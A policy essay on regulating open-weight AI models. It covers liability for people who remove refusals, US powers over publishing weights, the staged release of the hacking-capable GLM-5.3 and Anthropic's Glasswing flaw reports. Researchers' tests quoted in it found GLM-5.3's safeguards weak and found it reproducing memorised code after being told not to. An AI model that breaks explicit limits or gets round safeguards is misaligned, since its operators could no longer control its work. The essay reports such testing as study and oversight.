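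If lawmakers regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest starting with models whose original developers already have safety duties. The rules would apply if a modifier knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or if there were other reasons to believe that the modification had created unacceptable risk. Covered modifiers would have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had controlled it, for instance by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

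The difference from existing law is clear if a hobbyist spends $200 removing the refusals from an advanced open chatbot and shares the result for free:

| Rule | Duties of the hobbyist | Duties of the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | None | Assess and reduce systemic risk, if the model is above the threshold |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None, without commercial activity | Pay for damage caused by defects in its own version |
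| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including from the altered copy |
| SB 53 | No duty to restore safeguards | Publish its approach to risk and report certain incidents |
| AI Transparency Act | None for a chatbot that produces only text | None for a chatbot that produces only text |
| Williams and colleagues' proposal | Register, and show that the risk is acceptable or controlled | Consider likely modifications before release |

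Only the proposal would impose a duty on the hobbyist for removing the safeguards. This duty matches the principle closely, since someone who deliberately removes refusals knows what they are doing and controls whether the result is shared. It would also affect legitimate researchers who need a model without safeguards. They could comply by keeping the model on a secure computer, but would still have to register. Williams and colleagues would consider an exemption where the original developer has shown that the model is not dangerous even without safeguards.

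A rule based on knowledge can also reward people for not investigating, which is a drawback of SB 1000's otherwise sensible decision not to make developers monitor their users. Such a rule also doesn't cover people who weaken a model's refusals by accident. Clear warnings and simple tests supplied with the weights would probably help them more than the threat of a penalty.

Criminals would not register either. The proposal would mainly affect people who openly publish models without safeguards, and sites could ask them for proof of registration before hosting their files.

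## United States federal powers over the publication of weights

Withholding a model's weights is the only sure way to stop people from modifying it without its developer's consent, since anyone who has the weights can still change them despite tamper resistance, licences and legal duties. Withholding works only as long as nobody steals the weights, and it does not stop people from modifying other models.

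A company can withhold its own weights, but it is much less clear that the American government can make it do so. Congress has passed no law for that purpose, so officials have relied on advice, voluntary agreements and export controls.

### Monitoring and the 2025 export rule

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the government to study models with widely available weights (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the study. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence of marginal risk, and to act if restrictions later proved necessary.

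The advice to monitor was reasonable, but monitoring is useful only if officials have the power to act when the evidence changes, and a report could not give them that power. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight releases.

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published an export rule that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Gomes points out that it excluded models whose weights were public. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights worldwide. The department believed that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also excluded closed models less capable than the best open ones, since controlling those would have achieved little.

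Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, so companies never had to comply with the control on weights.

### Voluntary access and the June directive

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

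Early access could be especially useful for an open-weight model, because officials could warn the developer of a danger before the weights are public. But the developer could ignore the warning. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify only if it was also good at hacking.

The order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing for publishing or distributing models. This guarantee is weak because it applies only to that section, another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

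Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that the department told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. According to *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, by the software security company Corgea, the government lifted the controls after three weeks, and Fable returned for everyone but Mythos only for a more limited group.

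In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, calls the controls "unprecedented". They probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), thought the Act gave the government "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Treating the use of a hosted model as an export was the doubtful step, because customers send questions and receive answers but never the weights.

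Publishing weights looks much more like an export, because foreigners can then obtain the model itself. But export regulations generally do not cover publicly available technology and software, so the Commerce Department would probably have to change them before it could require a licence for an open release. It has made such an exception before, for some encryption software.

Reason also argues that the promise in the executive order means little if a company that releases a model without clearance can face severe restrictions afterwards. This argument is stronger for open weights. The government could stop Anthropic's customers from using Fable within hours, but it could not have recalled the weights if Anthropic had published them. An official who fears a dangerous open release therefore has a strong reason to intervene beforehand, whether or not the official has a clear legal power to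 do so.

Such pressure can be informal. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request about Mythos that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, though doing so risked worsening its relations with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The administration's August framework for reviewing models has not made the position much clearer. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the government had still not published the framework and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

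### Bills that would let the government block a model

A draft Senate bill would give the government an explicit power to block the release of AI models it judged unsafe, so that it would not have to improvise. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Senate aides and others told Reuters about the bill in September. Companies could challenge the government's decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the bill would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

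The negotiators had published no text, and the talks soon stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two days after that article appeared, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). As of December 2026, the power to block a release remains a proposal.

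Members of the House of Representatives have suggested other designs. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bill drafted by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would have independent organisations check the most powerful models. If one of these organisations found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it (Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, opinion article). A later bill would let the Commerce Department restrict a model in an emergency (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026).

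Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. Requiring a kill switch could amount to a ban on publishing the most powerful models unless lawmakers exempted copies outside the developer's control, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

### What a ban could reach

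A federal ban would work best against American developers that had not yet published a model. There are few of them, the government knows who they are, and they have a lot to lose. The ban would also affect criminals, because they could not download an unreleased model, at least until a comparable one appeared elsewhere.

The government could also order American hosting sites to remove a model. Hugging Face would probably comply quickly, but copies would remain on foreign sites and file-sharing networks. Targeting cloud companies would be more useful for the largest models. Few people own hardware that can run a model the size of Kimi K3, so most users depend on a company to run it for them. This approach would not work for small models that people can run on a laptop.

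The federal government can also limit what Americans buy. It can choose what its own agencies buy, and in 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, though people who kept using Kaspersky's products faced no penalty. A similar ban on Chinese models could keep them out of American companies, but the emergency powers law behind such bans exempts "informational materials", and it is unsettled whether weights qualify.

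Federal powers mostly do not reach foreign developers. In July, Uren thought the administration was certain to add Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, its main trade restriction list, but by mid-October it had not listed the developers of the leading open models. Listing these developers would limit what American companies could sell them, including chips, which might slow their work. Listing alone would not stop them from publishing weights or stop Americans from downloading those weights.

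Export controls are also poorly suited to open models. An article on Just Security argues that they would require developers to check the identity of everyone who received the weights, which would end open access, and would leave Americans who misused models at home largely unaffected. Another Just Security article, from August 2026, warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models, because many cannot afford to rely on closed ones.

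These limits are a stronger argument against a ban than against testing models before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that developers of both open and closed models should be required to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

### Whether weights are speech

Any law that required permission to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking before a court has found their speech unlawful. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software.

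Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. As an essay in Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused to let him share the source code or his academic paper about it. He sued, and a district court held that both were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, partly because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's reasoning is influential but not binding.

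In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website challenged the export rules that restricted him. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to share ideas about programming. The court said judges should also consider what the code does when someone runs it. The government could restrict code if the restriction served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdened no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

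Weights differ from source code because people do not write them or normally read them. The Lawfare essay on Bernstein argues they are instructions for a machine and therefore not speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* treats AI systems as tools for producing expression, which would receive weaker protection than speech.

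Others think weights have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than ordinary software. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of human expression and so deserve the same protection as "pure speech". The government would then have to show that its rule was the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the NTIA also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

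The argument against treating weights as speech seems stronger for the numbers themselves because an automatic process produced them, which is much the same reason that copyright probably does not protect them. But a court could find that a researcher who publishes weights is communicating a scientific result. The approach in *Junger* would let judges recognise this and still take the danger into account. It would also make marginal risk legally relevant, because the government would struggle to show that a ban served an important interest if people could already download an equally dangerous model.

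### Protections for a licensing system

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that, because it is unclear whether weights are speech, any licensing system should include First Amendment protections from the start. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship:

- Officials must decide within a short, fixed period.
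- If they want to forbid a film, they must go to court and prove their case.
- The court must rule promptly.

The appeals panel in Bernstein's case found that the encryption rules lacked such protections. The Supreme Court has since held that permit systems that ignore the content of speech, such as a city's rules for events in its parks, do not need all of them. The government might argue that a licence requirement based on a model's hacking ability is similar to those systems.

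Export controls would satisfy the *Freedman* conditions poorly. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review of government agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. The Senate draft would allow a court challenge but seems to leave the company to start it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft comes closer to meeting the conditions, because an attorney general would have to persuade a court before a model was prohibited. Trahan's later bill would put the burden of proof on the government. It would also bar the government from using other federal powers on the same ground, so officials could not avoid the bill's protections by issuing an export directive.

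These protections carry risks, because judges may find it hard to assess classified tests, and a wrong decision to allow an open release could not be undone. But *Freedman* permits a brief delay while officials and the court decide. A mandatory pause of about 30 days, the period in Executive Order 14409, would give the government time to test a model and go to court, but would not let it block a release indefinitely by doing nothing.

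### Laws and proposals that protect use or release

Some lawmakers want to limit the government's power over AI instead. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, requires state and local governments to show that any restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Act counts protecting people from harmful deepfakes as a compelling interest, so governments can still pass laws against particular harms, but it makes restricting the tools difficult.

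The Act would probably protect people in Montana who run or fine-tune models at home from a broad state ban, but it does not expressly protect publishing weights. Because a state cannot limit federal power, the Act also would not prevent the federal government from blocking a model if Congress authorized it to do so.

A federal law could protect open release directly. The Cato Institute reports that Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which would also let courts block a model, contains significant protections for open-source AI.

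The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering AI companies a safe harbour from antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Leading AI companies want this legal protection so that they can cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. American companies now release open models irregularly, which makes it hard for other businesses to plan around them.

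A company could refuse the bargain, so the proposal raises fewer constitutional problems than compulsory licensing. It would also give the public something in return for weaker competition rules. But a schedule would put pressure on evaluators to approve models on time, and they would need to test versions with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Models a generation behind the best closed ones would be the safest to include, because they would add least to what attackers can already download.

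## The staged release of GLM-5.3

A developer can also delay an open release without a government order. The Chinese company Z.ai did so in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at hacking. Selected partners tested it first, and Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, an approach called staged release.

### The announcement and the delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from later training. Removing texts about hacking from the original training data would therefore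 probably not have prevented these gains.

Z.ai's results included these:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws and confirming they are real) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, attribute the last column to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, but the model card lists the same scores under Fable 5, the version with safeguards against hacking. On these figures, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Anthropic's model at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. The comparison is rough, though. The technology firm noze points out in its *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai adjusted the six hours for how fast each model produces text, so they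 are not clock hours. Z.ai also does not list the American models among those it tested itself on ExploitGym.

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, among the testers. It reports that the testers found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai publicised more than 2,400 flaws on the day of the announcement, so the testers must have done much of this work before the two-week delay.

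Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open-weight release. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner was not an independent source, but a single counterexample would disprove his claim.

Z.ai said it would use the time to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It described software to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make the model reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Of these measures, only the training stays with the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

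*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking. A two-week delay has little direct effect on misuse. If withholding a model prevented $4.8 million of harm a year, withholding it for two weeks would prevent less than $200,000. The value of the delay therefore depends on whether the tests can change the decision to release, and on how much defenders accomplish before the weights are released.

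### The weights and their licence

Accounts of the release date differ. noze dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline, and Featherless' model listing, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives the same day. Others give 28 August. Z.ai may have created the download page on the earlier date and announced the release on the later one. Either way, the public waited no more than two weeks.

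According to noze, the licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word and adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The licence does not forbid hacking or any other use.

The review applies only to the largest cloud companies, which already have security staff and reputations to protect. Smaller hosts are exempt, even if they don't vet their customers. The review could have been a useful safeguard if it had covered them too, because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and most users therefore depend on cloud companies, which can monitor them.

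Hosting is also becoming less of a chokepoint. Within days of the release, people had published compressed copies of GLM-5.3, which need less memory because they store each weight less precisely. One set had 74,544 downloads by 2 September. Z.ai had also released GLM-5.3-Flash, a version less than half the size, under the ordinary MIT licence. By the same date it had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

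### What outside testers found

The United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already tested the previous model, GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 and ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

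Twelve days later Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether the model could build a complete attack without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded 56 times. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a gap that could be due to chance.

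Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. GLM-5.3, an open model, reached a similar level less than five months later, within the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated. By then Anthropic had a newer model, which was well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building attacks in Z.ai's own comparison.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its analysis also defends its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview. However, Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Others found similar gains in ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

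The security research firm Irregular tested longer attacks, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. It ran the officially released weights through 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out interdependent steps, and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It used access to one application to reach internal services, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

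Completing a scenario "at least once" does not show how reliably the model can do it. An attacker may be able to try repeatedly, but failed attempts can alert a real company's security staff.

Outside tests also found the model's safeguards weak.

Irregular's other experiments give a reason to be careful with test scores. The researchers added flaws to open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, code remembered from training had helped the model. A model that remembers the original program can find an added flaw by comparing the two versions. Memory does not help in the same way with a flaw that was always there, because the remembered version contains it too.

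Z.ai limited internet access during its own tests to prevent cheating, but a model can still remember code from its training. GLM-5.3's CyberGym score may therefore overstate how well the model would find new flaws. Irregular saw closed models rely on memory too, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers told it not to. A company that runs the model as an agent would have to consider both how well the model hacks and how reliably it follows limits on its work.

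### Six weeks without a publicly attributed attack

On 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic's warning. According to Blanco, Lambert pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

How much this evidence shows depends on how likely investigators are to discover which model an attacker used. They can often recover malicious programs and records of activity on the victim's network, but these seldom identify a model that ran on the attacker's own computer. The provider of a closed model can search its records and connect an account to an attack, but Z.ai has no such records for copies that other people run. Closed models may therefore have more documented misuse even if attackers use open ones just as often.

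Suppose investigators have a 5% chance of tracing each serious attack to GLM-5.3 and saying so publicly within the six-week period. If there had been 10 such attacks, the chance of no public report would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With 100 attacks, it would be less than 1%. On these assumptions, the absence of a report is good evidence that there weren't many attacks, but weak evidence that there weren't a few. Delays would weaken this evidence further, since attackers need time to adopt a model and victims may take months to notice an intrusion.

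The 5% is only an illustration, and the true figure may be higher in some cases. Investigators can sometimes identify the tools attackers used. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, for example, researchers at Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

Lambert's point is still a fair answer to anyone who predicted immediate and obvious damage. It is less useful for judging the risk of a rare but severe attack, or what could happen over the years in which people will be able to use and improve the model. Governments could learn more by tracking harms directly, such as how many organisations suffer break-ins and how soon attackers exploit newly published flaws. An increase in harm would not prove that GLM-5.3 was responsible, because closed models were improving at the same time, but the figures would show whether defences were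 keeping up.

### A release rule that depends on resilience

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai. Tse and colleagues propose judging a release on four dimensions:

- The deployment environment is where and how people run the model, including any oversight. For open weights it ranges from a hospital to a criminal's own server.
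- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. For misuse, the framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources similar to the developer's.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do in the hands of the best-resourced modifier. A developer must therefore test altered versions as well as the one it plans to publish.
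- Societal resilience covers defences such as better computer security and checks on DNA orders.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for comparing the two and ask developers to make an overall judgement.

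Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The risk of publishing it might be acceptable if hospitals repair serious flaws within a week, but could be too high if they take six months. Better defences could allow more open releases, which gives developers and governments a reason to invest in defence. By this reasoning, delaying a release is useful if defences improve in the meantime. Publishing the weights can also raise resilience by giving defenders a tool, but Tse and colleagues accept that this lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

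The rule refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but anyone in the world can download open weights, and the framework does not resolve which society should count. A developer in Beijing might reasonably judge that large Chinese companies are ready for a model while clinics in a poorer country are not. Developers could hardly publish any capable model if they had to wait for the least prepared country to be ready, but if they considered only their own country, people elsewhere would bear risks that nobody had considered. The testers named in the GLM-5.3 case were all Chinese, though fixes to widely used software would also have protected people abroad.

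The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish a green model's weights if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. A yellow model needs restrictions or staged release, and a red one should stay unpublished while the developer reassesses it. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of weighing different release options, but they do not assign it to a zone.

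The staged release suggests that Z.ai initially treated the model as yellow. But publishing the weights meant that the risk had to be acceptable even without working safeguards. Z.ai could have judged the risk acceptable after finding that the model added little to what attackers already had, or that defenders were ready. The framework does not show which of these, if either, Z.ai found.

### Which parts outsiders can check

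| Dimension | What outsiders can check | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Which public sites and cloud companies offer the model | How people use private copies |
| Threat source | Which altered versions people share openly | Who downloaded the weights, and why |
| Enabling capability | What the published model can do, including after fine-tuning | Test results the developer keeps private |
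| Societal resilience | Some indicators, such as how quickly organisations repair flaws | How much resilience the developer assumed |

Capability is the easiest of the four to check, and the American, Japanese and private tests of GLM-5.3 show that outsiders are willing to check it. But CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the release, too late to affect the release. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release, with the most thorough checks when an open model would exceed the best closed ones.

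To study use after release, they suggest looking at indirect evidence, such as abuse of similar closed models and altered copies on public sites. They acknowledge that this would miss much of the use. They leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm.

Because the threshold is a matter of judgement, outsiders would struggle to show that a developer had crossed it. Before releasing the weights, a developer could make its decision easier to check by publishing the results for versions without safeguards, its assumptions about defences, and the findings that would have led it to cancel the release. Without the last of these, staging may only delay a release that would happen whatever the findings were.

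The framework also excludes loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that acts outside human control, because the contributors found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke explicit instructions. This does not prove the contributors wrong, since closed models can do the same, but Z.ai cannot correct every copy of GLM-5.3.

### Open release and control in Chinese policy

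The Chinese government promotes open AI models. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. Tse and colleagues cite the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative when they argue that openness helps developing countries benefit from AI. Open release also suits Z.ai commercially. GLM-5.2's low cost had attracted foreign developers, and Z.ai's instructions for GLM-5.3 cover running it on Chinese-made Ascend chips as well as NVIDIA's.

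Chinese authorities also want control over how people use AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, and some of those services must pass a security assessment. The rules are less suited to a model that someone downloads and runs abroad.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules for open models, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds, but the model's licence prohibits no particular use. The recommendations may therefore have had little influence on the terms of release, though a list of prohibited uses would be hard to enforce anyway.

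The export limits that Beijing was reportedly considering in July would be a much stronger control. They could keep the most capable Chinese weights from attackers abroad, but foreign defenders would lose access too, and Chinese developers would lose many of the users that open release has brought them. Limits on new models would leave GLM-5.3 in circulation, so other countries would still have to defend against attacks that use it.

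## Early access for defenders and the record of software patching

Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders little time, but a capability usually takes months to spread from closed models to open ones. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still strengthen their defences.

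Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner starts from the falling cost of matching a given level of AI performance. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wants to keep a particular AI ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from terrorists therefore has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

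She also criticises supporters of open models who end the argument there, since attacks will still happen if restrictions fail. To lengthen the buffer, she proposes that developers delay the spread of a capability, as they already do by keeping their newest models private, and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Restrictions thus give a social framework time to develop. Much of the preparation, such as training staff at power and water companies or planning how to recover from a large attack, needs no AI.

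Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could also suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### How long the buffer is for hacking

The estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026. AISI looked for the closed models that performed about as well as two leading open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared their release dates.

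It used two kinds of tests. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those for people with no security background to those for experts with more than ten years' experience, though only eight were at the expert level. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

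The other kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main example had about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older, so the upper end of AISI's estimate of the lag applies only to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models.

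AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there were few of them and no staff were trying to stop the attacks. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The testers warned that the estimate could not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large advance in April. GLM-5.3 came close in less than five months. Attackers may also save money by waiting for open models. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

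### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to use this period for defence, and gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the project's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

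Progress on the open-source projects was slower. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but judged only 1,094 to be serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after open-source software. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

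By November the gap had grown. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's total had reached 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in its public ledger:

| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
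| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The 217 fixes are about 4% of the findings left after removing duplicates and withdrawals, and 0.6% of everything the models flagged.

### What the counts leave out

The ledger understates the number of fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's separate dashboard, which counted 629 flaws that maintainers had fixed, including those they fixed without replying to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by then.

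The two counts also show different trends. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. The dashboard gained 208 over the same period, based on the September count of 421 reported in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Much of the ledger's apparent standstill was therefore probably due to delays in recording fixes.

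The ledger also doesn't cover what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217. Companies can move faster than volunteers because they control their own code. In May, Anthropic said that business customers had used one of its publicly available models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Other omissions make the project look better than it was. Most of the 37,966 findings are unconfirmed. Anthropic says 94.2% are genuine, but Cornelißen points out that this rate comes from the 6,376 findings outside firms checked, about 17% of the total, and that it counts duplicates as genuine. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

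False alarms take up time that maintainers could spend on fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 for which VulnCheck gives results, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company has too few people to check what its models find. Anthropic now lets maintainers ask for unchecked reports, which speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to them.

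Cornelißen's own scanning project has reported only 120 flaws, but he says it checks each one before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. VulnCheck, Anthropic and Cornelißen all have a commercial or professional interest in how people judge these tools, but all three describe human checking as a bottleneck.

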